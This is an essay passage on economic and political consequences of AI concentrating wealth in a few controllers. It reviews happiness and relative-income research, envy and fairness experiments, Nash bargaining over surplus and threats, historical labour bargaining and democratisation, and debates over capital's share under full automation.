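The economist Richard Easterlin started the modern debate in 1974, when he found that rich Americans reported being happier than poor Americans, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer later noted that between 1946 and 1991 American income per head rose about two and a half times, the same increase the 990 receive, while average happiness fell from 2.4 to 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 3. One explanation is that people judge their income against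 other people's, so they feel better when their income rises relative to others' but not when everyone's rises together.

In 2008, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged this with far more data, including a Gallup poll of more than 130 countries. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, and that this pattern held at every level of income. A given percentage difference in income went with about the same difference in satisfaction between countries as within them. If only relative income within a country mattered, people in richer countries should not have been more satisfied. In their data, people with two and a half times the income had life satisfaction about 0.3 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average person past roughly 12% of the population.

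Rich countries also tend to have better hospitals and governments, so income may explain only part of why their people are happier. Easterlin replied that over ten years or more, countries that grow faster do not become happier faster. His best example was China, where consumption per head rose at least fourfold between 1990 and 2010 while life satisfaction fell and then only partly recovered. He and his colleagues attributed this to rising unemployment and a weaker safety net. If they were right, insecurity cancelled the benefits of growth in China, so the example does not show that growth has none.

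Lotteries give cleaner evidence because chance picks the winners. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw, and compared winners of large prizes with players who had the same chance of winning. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by about 0.04 standard deviations, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. But winners also become richer relative to their neighbours, which may explain part of the increase in satisfaction.

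### Neighbours, colleagues and tax records

In *Neighbors as Negatives*, Luttmer (2005) matched survey answers from about 10,000 American adults, interviewed twice several years apart, to average earnings in their area. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours were less happy. A rise in the neighbours' earnings lowered happiness about as much as an equal fall in a person's own income. Because the survey followed the same people over time, Luttmer could largely rule out that the pattern arose because unhappy people move to rich areas.

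In *Money and Happiness*, Boyce, Brown and Moore (2010) made the stronger claim that income matters only because it determines rank. They used 86,679 answers that about 12,000 British adults gave between 1997 and 2004. Going from the lowest income to the highest raised life satisfaction by 0.29 standard deviations, and once they accounted for a person's rank, actual income did not help predict life satisfaction. The same held when they ranked people only against others of the same region, age group, or sex and education.

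They also found that people give more weight to those above them. Someone with 600 people below her and 400 above has a simple rank of 0.6. The data fitted best when each person above counted 1.75 times as much as each person below, which lowers her perceived rank to 600 ÷ (600 + 1.75 × 400), or 0.46.

There are reasons to doubt the stronger claim. Rank and income are so closely related that their effects are hard to separate. A statistical model using rank explained 8.38% of the variation in life satisfaction, and one using income explained 8.26%. When Boyce and colleagues followed the same people as their rank changed, the estimated effect of rank fell from 0.29 to 0.06. Much of the original link may therefore come from lasting differences between people, such as temperament, although errors in reported incomes would also lower the estimate.

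If rank were all that mattered, neither the extra 120 units nor the wider gap in the worked example would affect the 990, because the same ten people are above them before and after AI.

Experiments on pay avoid some of these difficulties. In 2008 the Sacramento Bee, a California newspaper, set up a website where anyone could look up state employees' salaries. Card, Mas and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality at Work*, told a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses about the site by email. A few days later they surveyed everyone and analysed 6,411 replies. The email raised the share of people who had used the site from 19% to nearly 50%.

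Those who earned less than the median in their department became less satisfied with their pay and jobs, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The share who said they were very likely to look for another job rose by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. The lowest-paid quarter accounted for most of this. People above the median did not become noticeably more satisfied. Since many who got the email never visited the site, the effect on those who did could be up to 3.6 times as large.

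Only about a fifth of staff answered the survey, and its questions were about jobs rather than life as a whole. Still, nobody's pay had changed, so the email can only have changed what people knew. A worker who cared only about her own prospects might even have welcomed learning that colleagues earned more, as a sign that her own pay could rise.

In 2001, Norwegian newspapers made everyone's income easy to look up online. Using surveys from 1985 to 2013, Perez-Truglia (2020) found in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians then grew by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. These gaps could have grown because richer people felt better, because poorer people felt worse, or both, so it is unclear whether average well-being fell.

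### Grade and health

The Whitehall studies are the best-known evidence that low rank makes people ill. The first began in 1967 with about 18,000 male civil servants in London. Over ten years, men in the lowest grade died at about three times the rate of men in the highest, and the rates for the middle grades fell in between. None of the men was destitute, and all could use the National Health Service. Smoking, blood pressure and other known risks explained less than half of the difference in deaths from heart disease.

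A second study, which began in 1985 with 10,308 men and women, linked much of the difference in heart disease to how little control people in low grades had over their work. If that is the cause, the harm has more to do with power than with envy, and taking orders all day could harm a messenger even if he never thinks about his superiors' salaries.

But illness can also keep people in low grades. Anne Case and Christina Paxson (2011) reanalysed the second study and found that civil servants with healthier childhoods entered at higher grades and won more promotions. Grade did little to predict later changes in self-reported health. The threefold difference in death rates is real, but nobody knows how much of it rank causes. The finding may also not apply to people without jobs, since they have no boss.

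### Unequal places

If low rank hurts, one might expect people in unequal places to be less happy. The largest test so far found that the average effect of inequality on wellbeing and mental health was equivalent to zero, according to the LIVES Centre's *A meta-analysis challenges the link between economic inequality and mental health* (2026). The test was a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, by Nicolas Sommet, who works at the LIVES Centre in Switzerland, and colleagues. *Nature* published it online in 2025. It covered 168 studies and more than 11 million people. The team tried 1,536 versions of the analysis and checked the result against Gallup polls of up to 2 million people.

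Earlier reviews had found small harms. *The association between income inequality and adult mental health* describes a review of 12 studies that put the risk of depression 19% higher in more unequal populations, and a review of nine that found a very weak link with mental health problems in general. Sommet's team judged about 80% of the research to be at high risk of bias, and asked other researchers for unpublished results, which are more likely to show no effect. *The effects of U.S. county and state income inequality on self-reported happiness* (Sommet and Elliot, 2022), a separate analysis, also found effects equivalent to zero.

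These findings don't contradict the experiments on pay, because they concern the size of income gaps rather than people's rank. Half of the people in any county earn less than its median, however far apart the incomes are. If people care about their rank but not about the size of the gap, an unequal county should be no unhappier on average than an equal one. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence against the idea that wide gaps depress people, but not against the idea that being near the bottom does.

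Greater inequality did, however, go with worse mental health in low-income samples, and it did harm during high inflation but not when prices were stable. The worked example is also far outside the range of the data. No country has an income Gini coefficient near the 0.89 that the society reaches after AI. South Africa, among the most unequal countries, is at about 0.63.

*Mind the gap* (2025), which used data from 71 countries, found that perceived inequality predicted wellbeing more strongly than measured inequality did. This could mean that people suffer only from gaps they notice, or that unhappy people notice more gaps.

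### Which comparisons count

Luttmer's result suggests a formula in which satisfaction depends on the logarithm of the ratio of a person's income to the income she compares it with. The outcome for one of the 990 then depends on whose income she compares hers with.

| She compares her income with | Change in that income | Change in the ratio | Effect on her satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
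| Her own income before AI | None | Up 2.5 times | A clear gain |
| That of others among the 990 | Up 2.5 times | None | None |
| The average for the whole society | Up 20 times | Down to one-eighth | As bad as losing seven-eighths of her income alone |

Most of the evidence suggests that people compare themselves with those close to them. Of the University of California staff who visited the salary website because of the email, 87% looked up colleagues in their own department, and only about a quarter looked up prominent employees. Card and colleagues also sent some staff at the Los Angeles campus a different email, about a site that listed the pay of the university's top administrators. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing ordinary people how much the controllers earn. The email had no significant effect on low-paid staff, but the sample was small (503 respondents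 got it), and many of them may never have opened the site.

Respect may also matter more than money. In *The Local-Ladder Effect* (2012), the psychologist Cameron Anderson and colleagues asked members of student groups to rate how much they respected and admired one another. The most respected members were happier, while family income and education made much less difference. In another of their studies, MBA students' happiness after graduation rose or fell with their standing among the people around them.

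Even a neighbour's wealth does not always make people less happy. Peter Kuhn and colleagues (2011) studied a Dutch lottery that awards prizes by postcode and found that people whose neighbours won were no less happy, but were more likely to buy a car. Perhaps people mind a neighbour's luck less than a colleague's higher salary because they may take the salary as a sign that their own work is worth less.

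So ten very rich strangers would probably do little direct harm to the mood of the other 990. This supports Thompson's side of the argument. But if each of the 990 compares herself mainly with the rest of the 990, she may also get little lasting pleasure from an income that rose for all of them at once, which counts against him. Thompson himself thinks phones have led people to compare themselves with the rich more, by showing everyone how the rich live. If he is right, research from before smartphones may understate the harm.

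The controllers could affect people's local standing more by eliminating their jobs than by being rich. Andrew Clark (2003) found in British data that losing a job hurts people less where many others around them are also out of work. If nobody worked, being jobless might carry little shame. The transition could be harder, when some people have lost their jobs and their neighbours still have theirs.

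### Envy and resentment

Suppose some of the 990 do mind. Philosophers disagree about when that is reasonable, and much depends on whether they feel envy or resentment.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick defined an envious person as someone who, if she can't have something herself, would rather nobody had it. To explain envy, he imagined a man in an isolated mountain village who sinks 15 basketball shots out of 150 when everyone else sinks one. The man thinks he is very good until the professional star Jerry West arrives. Nozick thought there was no standard of doing something well apart from how others do it, so self-esteem has to rest on differences between people.

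It follows that equal incomes would not end envy, because people would compare looks or intelligence instead. Nozick thought a society does better with many scales of worth and no agreement about which matters most, since most people can then find one on which they do well. This is some comfort to the 990, who can still be admired as cooks or parents. But it is less comfort if everyone agrees that control of AI matters most, or if AI cooks better than they do.

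In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls agreed that envy makes everyone worse off, since an envious person will give up something of her own to bring others down. He distinguished it from resentment, a moral feeling. Someone who resents another's wealth must be ready to say which institution is unjust or who did wrong. If a controller built his models by breaking a contract with one of the 990, she can resent his fortune without envying it.

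It can be hard to tell from outside whether someone is envious or has good reasons for minding the gap. In the earlier example, a fire that burned most of the controllers' units improved everyone else's chance in the lawsuit over the river, so a person could want that fire for good reasons. A better way to identify envy is to suppose that the controllers move to a distant island and can never use their wealth against anyone. If the person still wants that wealth to burn, and can't name anything unfair about how the controllers got it, she is probably envious.

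Rawls also thought that envy is sometimes excusable. A gap can be so large that it wounds a person's self-respect, and nobody can reasonably ask her to overcome her envy. He regarded this as a real loss because he counted self-respect as perhaps the most important thing a society distributes. He expected envy to turn hostile when people doubt their own worth and feel helpless, when they often experience the gap as humiliating, and when they see no way to improve their position except by hurting those above them.

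On this account, income is only part of the problem. The 990 might live contentedly beside the controllers if they had equal rights, a respected place in local clubs and communities, and some way to change their situation. If they instead had no work, no political influence and no prospect of catching up, Rawls's conditions would largely hold, and Thompson would be wrong to blame their discontent on a character defect.

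### What people pay to refuse an unequal split

Experiments can show how much people will give up to reject unfair treatment. In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and a second player, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about her own money would accept any offer above zero. In practice, proposers usually offer around 40% of the sum, and responders refuse offers below 20% about half the time.

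Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) explained this with a formula in which the satisfaction of a player who gets less than the other is her own share minus α (alpha) times the gap between their shares. If she refuses an offer of 20%, her α must be above one-third, because 0.2 − α × 0.6 must be below zero. Grieco's formula for states has the same form, so Fehr and Schmidt's also implies that the 990 would turn AI down even if they minded the gap only slightly.

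But most of these games are for small sums. Lisa Cameron (1999) ran the game in Indonesia for up to about three times a player's monthly spending, and responders became somewhat more willing to accept a given percentage as the stakes rose. Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) used much larger sums in villages in north-eastern India, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of work. They worded the instructions to encourage low offers. At the highest stakes, only one of 24 responders refused.

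Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't explain that, because multiplying both shares by the same number leaves its prediction unchanged. People seem willing to pay for fairness until it becomes very expensive. Each of the 990 would lose one and a half times her old income every year by refusing, so most would presumably accept, even if they thought the split was outrageous.

The 990's acceptance would suggest that they have much more to gain from the deal than they would lose in wounded pride. It would not make the split fair, because a seller who charges a traveller dying of thirst everything he has for water exploits him even though he agrees to pay.

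The games also help separate envy from resentment. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) gave proposers only two options. In every game, one option was to keep 8 points and offer 2, and the researchers varied the other.

| The proposer's other option | Responders who refused the 8–2 split |
| --- | --- |
| Keep 5, offer 5 | 44% |
| Keep 2, offer 8 | 27% |
| None (the other option was also 8–2) | 18% |
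| Keep 10, offer 0 | 9% |

The gap between the players is 6 points in every row, so a person who minded only the gap would refuse equally often in all four. Responders were far more likely to refuse when the proposer had passed up an equal split, which suggests they were reacting to how he had treated them. But 18% refused even when he had no choice, so some people seem to dislike the gap itself.

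Some responders will refuse an insulting offer even when refusing widens the gap. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) changed the rules so that the proposer kept his share whatever the responder did. Roughly a third of responders still refused very unequal offers, which left them with nothing and the proposer's share unchanged. Envy would not lead anyone to do this. Those who refused may have cared more about not going along with unfair treatment than about a small amount of money.

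By analogy, people would object more to the controllers' 1,800 units if the controllers could have shared them more evenly but chose not to. Altman's claim about floors and ceilings therefore matters here. If 200 units were the most that everyone else could get, the controllers would be like the proposer who had no better option.

### If nobody minded the gap

One way to sort complaints about being outranked is to ask whether they would still hold if nobody minded the gap. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the rulers use conditioning and a drug to keep the lower castes content with their place. We can imagine something similar making all of the 990 perfectly happy about the controllers' 1,800 units.

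If people didn't mind having low rank, complaints about hurt feelings would disappear. Such complaints still matter while people do mind, since misery is bad whatever causes it. But a change in attitudes, or less time spent looking at other people's luxuries, could in principle fix the problem without taking anything from anyone.

The danger would remain, and might grow, because contented people would be less likely to watch for a seizure. Everyone else would still have only a 10% chance of winning the lawsuit over the river. Most people would mind losing their water, even if the gap that caused the loss had never bothered them.

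Objections to unfair rule would also still apply. Many readers find Huxley's society appalling because its rulers have arranged for people never to object, so their contentment is weak evidence of consent. The same is true of the voters in Hadshar's scenario. If it is wrong for ten people to govern 990 who have no real say, it is still wrong when the 990 stop noticing.

A complaint about low status is harder to classify. Being someone's inferior is partly a matter of how people regard each other, and that part would disappear if no one, including the controllers, thought less of the 990. But the controllers could still give orders that others must obey, and if the Whitehall researchers were right about control at work, having to obey would still damage their health.

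A complaint can pass the test and still be wrong. The controllers may turn out to be harmless, and some philosophers see nothing wrong with unequal power that everyone accepts. But neither complaint depends on anyone being jealous, and Thompson's reply doesn't address either one.

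## Who gets the surplus when labour is no longer needed

The worked example gives everyone else 200 units but does not explain why the controllers would part with them. Before AI, the controllers needed workers and had to pay them. If machines can do all the work, the 990 must get their share some way other than wages.

### Splitting what a deal adds

Economists often start from a model by the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two parties who can gain by cooperating but must agree on how to divide the gain, such as an employer and a trade union. What a party gets without a deal is its fallback, and the surplus is whatever the deal produces beyond the two fallbacks. Nash assumed that both parties are rational and well informed, and that:

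1. They never settle on a deal if another one would be better for both.
2. If their situations are identical, they gain equally, because neither is the better bargainer.
3. If they would choose a certain deal from a long list, they would also choose it from any shorter list that includes it.

He proved that only one rule meets these conditions: the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains. If they can divide money freely and value each unit equally, they split the surplus in half. With a surplus of 20, gains of 10 and 10 multiply to 100, while gains of 12 and 8 multiply to 96.

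Suppose that before AI the controllers could make 10 units alone and everyone else could make 70. Together they make 100, so the surplus is 20 and each side gets half of it on top of what it could make alone. The controllers end up with 20 and everyone else with 80.

Suppose that after AI, the controllers' machines can make 1,930 units without anybody's help, while everyone else can still make 70 alone. Working together, they would make 2,000, the same as they make separately, so there is no surplus to divide. Everyone else gets 70, an eighth less than before, in a society that produces 20 times as much. They get even that only if they keep the land and energy they need to work for themselves, and the controllers could outbid them for both.

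Higher output does not cause this result. If the machines were useless without workers, the controllers alone could still make only 10, the surplus would be 1,920, and the other 990 people would get 1,030. For the 990 to get 200 by bargaining over their work, the two sides together would have to make 260 units more than they could separately, or 13% of output. A gain of 20 units, or 1% of output, would restore the 990's old income of 80.

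If the work of the 990 adds nothing, 130 of their 200 units must come from somewhere else. They could vote to tax the controllers, the law could give them ownership of some of the machines, or the controllers could give them the units voluntarily. Failing that, the 990 could threaten the controllers.

### What a threat is worth

In Nash's first model, neither party could affect the other without its consent, so threats played no part. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the model to include them. Suppose everyone else could disrupt the controllers' business and cost them 260 units, at no cost to themselves. The controllers' fallback drops to 1,670. A deal that avoids the disruption saves 260, and each side gets half, so the controllers have 1,800 and everyone else has 200.

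| What happens without a deal | Controllers' fallback | Everyone else's fallback | Controllers get | Everyone else gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No disruption | 1,930 | 70 | 1,930 | 70 |
| Disruption that costs everyone else nothing | 1,670 | 70 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Disruption that costs everyone else 60 | 1,670 | 10 | 1,830 | 170 |
| Disruption, and the controllers destroy everyone else's 70 in return | 1,670 | 0 | 1,835 | 165 |

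A threat helps the side making it if the other side believes it and would be hurt more if it were carried out. Strikers lose wages, so an employer may doubt that they will hold out. Abreu and Pearce (2015) found in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly.

Poor people may also settle for less because failed talks would hurt them more. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) presents a model in which a tougher stance always raises the risk that talks collapse, and the more cautious player gets a smaller share. In the second row of the table, Nash's rule gives everyone else about 175 units instead of 200 if each side values income by its logarithm.

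A strike's success depends heavily on how well the other side can manage without the strikers, as two British coal strikes show. When miners walked out in early 1974, coal supplied most of the country's electricity, and the government had already put much of industry on a three-day week to save fuel. It called an election and lost office, and the next government gave the miners a large raise. By the time miners struck again in 1984, a new government had stockpiled coal at the power stations. It also burned more oil during the strike, and many miners kept working. The strikers went back after a year without winning any concessions. AI that could do any job would let employers manage without strikers indefinitely.

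While workers still have leverage, they can use it to protect their future leverage. American dockworkers struck for three days in 2024, won a raise of about 62% over six years, and then got a contract that kept full automation out of their ports.

People can withhold information as well as work. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers and ordinary users pool the information they produce and bargain with AI companies over its use. They also want governments to confirm that such alliances don't break competition law. A company would barely notice if one writer refused to license her work, but it might suffer badly if a whole profession did. The proposal has the great merit of being peaceful. But companies already hold copies of most of what people have published, so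 the leverage comes from new information and lasts only while AI systems need humans to provide it.

### Scarce workers after the Black Death

The plague that reached Europe in 1347 killed perhaps a third to a half of the population within a few years. Land was as plentiful as before but workers were scarce, so each worker added more to output. If workers' pay depended only on how much landowners needed them, it should have risen everywhere.

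Labourers' pay rose in much of western Europe after the Black Death. In 1351 the English parliament ordered labourers to accept their old wages, but landowners still competed for workers. Over the next century real wages roughly doubled, and by about 1500 serfdom had largely disappeared from England. In much of eastern Europe, lords instead tied peasants to the land. A Polish law of 1496 sharply limited peasants' right to leave their villages, and the Russian law code of 1649 bound Russian peasants to the land permanently.

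The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarce labour gives landowners a motive to impose serfdom, since free workers would be expensive. In Nash's terms, a peasant who can move to another lord has a good fallback, and a law that returns runaways removes that fallback. The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that population could not explain why the two halves of Europe diverged. He thought western peasants had stronger village organisations and were better able to resist their lords.

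The comparison is imperfect because the plague may have hit parts of Poland less hard, and eastern serfdom became stricter only a century or more after the plague, when lords were growing grain to sell in the west. It is still good evidence that workers can gain nothing from being badly needed if someone can force them to stay.

If AI makes human labour worthless, it could remove the motive for forced labour as well as the motive for paying wages, but the people who control it might still want the land that former workers live on.

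### The vote as a promise elites can't easily break

In 1381 English rebels marched into London, and the 14-year-old King Richard II granted them charters that ended serfdom. Within weeks, once the rebels had gone home, he revoked the charters. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, built a theory of democracy on this kind of problem:

1. A rich elite governs a poor majority. In some years the poor are able to revolt, and in others they are too disorganised.
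2. When a revolt threatens, the elite can offer the poor either money or the vote.
3. The elite will stop the money when the danger passes. If the poor have the vote, they can go on setting taxes themselves.

Suppose a revolt would be worth 20 units a year to the poor, and the elite can transfer at most 30 units a year. If the poor can revolt in only one year out of ten, the transfers will average about 3 units a year, so the poor will reject them and revolt. Having the vote would bring them 30 units every year, so they would accept it instead of revolting. But if they can revolt in nine years out of ten, the transfers will average 27 units a year, and the elite can buy peace without giving up power.

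A better-organised poor population may therefore be less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Britain and France extended the vote, while Germany, which had the largest socialist party in nineteenth-century Europe, created a welfare state and left its old elite in control.

Their main case is Britain. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform bill of 1831, told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Britain extended the vote further in 1867 and 1884. The Gini coefficient for incomes in England and Wales fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute part of the fall in inequality to a growing share of skilled workers, so the vote does not explain all of it.

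In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) tested whether fear of revolt won votes for reform. During the Swing riots, from August 1830 to early 1831, landless farm labourers in England burned haystacks and smashed the threshing machines that were replacing them. Most of the riots fell between two general elections, the second of which was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies.

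On average, pro-reform politicians won 43% of a constituency's seats in 1830 and 57% in 1831. Nearby riots explain about half of this rise by the simplest estimate and all of it by other methods. Because rioting could have been more common in places that already leaned towards reform, Aidt and Franck compared places by their travel time from the village of Sevenoaks, from which the riots spread along roads. They also checked that the riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which was held before most of the rioting.

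Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, examined how members of parliament voted on the bill in March 1831, when it passed by 302 votes to 301. They found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform influenced the vote, and that urban unrest had some influence but rural unrest had none. The Swing riots seem to have frightened nearby voters more than the politicians in London. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, report that credible threats also led to reform elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

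The rioters gained little. Troops put down the riots, and the Reform Act of 1832 gave farm labourers no vote. The Act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, mostly by adding people with some property. A threat from the poor can thus make elites share power with another group, in this case people who might have joined or led the poor.

The theory is less comforting if AI ends the threat of revolt for good. Acemoglu and Robinson assumed that elites can't take the vote back, because people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties. But in their own account of France, all men could vote in 1849, and a year later new restrictions disenfranchised 2.8 million of them. Controllers who no longer feared a revolt could try the same thing.

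### Whether anyone will still need workers

Forecasters disagree widely about how close AI will come to making labour unnecessary. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) divides them into three camps. The alarmed include the economist Anton Korinek and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thinks AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The patient, including Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, expect the change to take decades. The excited think AI will create more work than it destroys, though some, such as the economist David Autor, consider this possible but not certain.

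Recent test results support the more alarmed view of what AI can do. Judges compared answers from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model released in March 2026, with professionals' answers on 220 professional tasks designed by experts, and rated the model's answers as good or better 83% of the time. But a job is more than a series of well-specified tasks, and employers may be slow to reorganise around AI.

If even a few essential jobs still need people, workers could do very well. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, written with Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell compares this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. If the owners dig so many wells that the desert becomes a swamp, water becomes so cheap that their total income falls, and everyone else benefits. In the same way, abundant AI could become cheap while people pay more and more for whatever only humans can do. Trammell and Patel expect this to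 end once machines can do everything.

Some economists reply that people will always find work through comparative advantage, which makes it profitable to hire someone who is worse at every job if the better worker's time is limited. Computing power is limited too, so the controllers might still hire people for the tasks where machines have the smallest lead. This is a sound reason to expect some trade, but it guarantees only that nobody who trades voluntarily does worse than her fallback. The 990 would get at least 70 units between them, but could still get less than the 80 they used to have.

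Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017) that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, so with enough redistribution AI could leave everyone better off. In the worked example, the controllers have 1,930 units, and 10 would make up for the fall from 80 to 70. But if nobody needs the losers, the winners have no commercial reason to pay them, so whether they do is a political question.

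Workers may also lose through the price of AI. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, modelled a dominant AI supplier that charges other firms about as much as it can without driving them back to human workers. That limit depends on what displaced workers can earn elsewhere. A higher price for a machine normally helps the workers it replaced, but in some of their models it harms them a second time, because they don't get their jobs back and the goods they buy stay expensive.

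The economist William Nordhaus suggested that even if capital took nearly all income, labour's income would still grow very fast. Athey and Scott Morton ask whether workers would benefit from that growth if what the machines make remained expensive. Their model treats AI as an import whose profits leave the country, so the results apply best to countries that have no AI industry of their own or where few people receive the profits.

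### "Sufficient for destruction"

Trammell and Patel dispute some writers' fear that democracy will fail once workers lose their economic power. They argue that real power may consist in being necessary for production or in being "sufficient for destruction", and that people could keep the second kind after losing the first. Their example is a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. They describe the current illegality of such threats as a political fact, not a technological one.

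They don't recommend blackmail. They hope for a system that gives people enough power to demand a say in laws and resources, but not enough to ruin the world. They compare this to how people now have to go to the gym because physical work no longer keeps them fit. Similarly, a society without work would have to give people power deliberately. The aim is reasonable, but the virus shows how hard it would be to achieve.

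Unlike a strike, a virus can't be called off once it is released, and it would kill the poor as well as the rich. If each of the 990 people could release one and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a given year, by malice or accident, there would be a 63% chance of at least one release that year. A blackmailer would also keep the money for himself, and paying him would encourage others.

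In Nash's model, a side can even gain by making a more destructive threat. If the 990 could destroy 1,000 of the controllers' units by sacrificing all 70 of their own, and the controllers believed the threat, the 990 would get 535 units instead of 200. Both sides would therefore have a reason to prepare more destructive threats and to appear reckless enough to carry them out.

The controllers would also have a reason to remove the threat. It costs them 130 units a year in the original example, so they would gain if they could remove it by spending less than that on surveillance, guarded data centres and robot police. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a robotic army could make revolts much easier to suppress. Most of the 990 would probably welcome surveillance that stopped someone from making a virus, but it could also detect people planning a strike.

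## Whether an early lead in AI keeps growing

The worked example stops after a single jump in output, when the controllers have nine times as much as everyone else put together. That ratio could later rise, fall or stay the same. In a simple model, a party with resources *x* grows each year at this rate:

growth rate = *g* × *x*^φ

Here *g* is the same for everyone, and φ (phi) measures how size affects growth. If φ = 0, size doesn't affect growth and the ratio between two parties never changes. If φ is above 0, the larger party grows faster and pulls away, and if φ is below 0, the smaller party grows faster and catches up.

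Suppose a follower starts at 1 and a leader at 2, and a party of size 1 grows at 10% a year.

| φ | Follower after 4 years | Leader after 4 years | Leader ÷ follower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 1.40 | 2.40 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 1.49 | 2.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 10 | 6 |

With φ = 1, the formula makes the leader infinitely large after five years, so real growth would have to slow before then.

For any value of φ, the follower takes the same path as the leader after a fixed delay, which is ten years in the first row, about seven in the second and five in the third. The ratio changes because the leader grows by different amounts during that delay. If growth keeps speeding up, a follower that stays six months behind can therefore have a smaller and smaller fraction of what the leader has.

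### Capital that no longer needs workers

The best-known argument that the gap will widen is the essay that Trammell and Patel published in December 2025. They started from the economist Thomas Piketty, who claimed that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future. They reason as follows:

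1. Capital, such as machines and buildings, has so far been a complement to labour. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so when the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose.
2. Full automation would make capital a substitute for labour. Robots would stay useful as they multiplied, and capital's share of income, historically 20–40% in rich countries, would approach 100%.
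3. Income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital.
4. The gap would go on widening, because the rich save more and can buy better investments, and rising wages would no longer correct it.
5. Nearly everything would end up with those who started richest, saved most and invested for long-term growth, or with their heirs.

For the first step, Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. For the third step, they put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which would gain little from automation. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest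 that the income Gini could reach about 0.95 even if everyone saved the same fraction and earned the same return.

In the model above, φ is above 0 when richer people earn higher returns, but different saving rates can widen the gap even when φ = 0. Suppose all income in the worked example comes from capital that earns 20% a year, and the controllers save half their income while everyone else saves a tenth. The controllers' wealth then grows by 10% a year and everyone else's by 2%. After 30 years, everyone else's income has risen from 200 units to 362, but their share of output has fallen from 10% to about 1%.

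Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import machines for their underused workers to use. Owning natural resources would not help much, because only about 5% of the world's income comes from them.

Trammell and Patel's remedy is a high, progressive tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances. They accept that it would slow growth. The tax would need to be worldwide, because robot factories could move almost anywhere. If capital grows by 100% a year and owners put all new investment into a low-tax country, its capital could double relative to a high-tax country's within a year. The low-tax country might then outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

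In a later addition, they noted that a flat tax on spending, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving. But it would leave ownership of capital concentrated, so it would raise the 990's income more than their power.

### Replies to Trammell and Patel

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht objects that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. Reaching it, he explains, would require one of two extreme conditions: either machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital accumulates forever without its return falling below what investors need.

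The second condition is hard to meet because fast progress makes machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% net return, a new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. Otherwise, accumulation stops, perhaps when capital's share of income reaches 70% or 80%.

Trammell has since called the effect on capital's share ambiguous. In a later interview, Patel asked him and the economist Alex Imas what would stay scarce. People might buy all the machine-made goods they want and spend the rest of their money on services they prefer to get from a human, such as a ballet performance or a diagnosis delivered in person by a doctor.

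Trammell still expects the opposite. He said a medieval Mongolian might have predicted that richer descendants would have enough horses and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers, but people invented other things to buy. Imas stressed that economists lack the data about demand to settle the question.

This dispute matters a lot for wages but less for power. If 80% of income went to capital and the controllers owned all the capital, they would still outspend everyone else by four to one and have an 80% chance of winning the lawsuit over the river.

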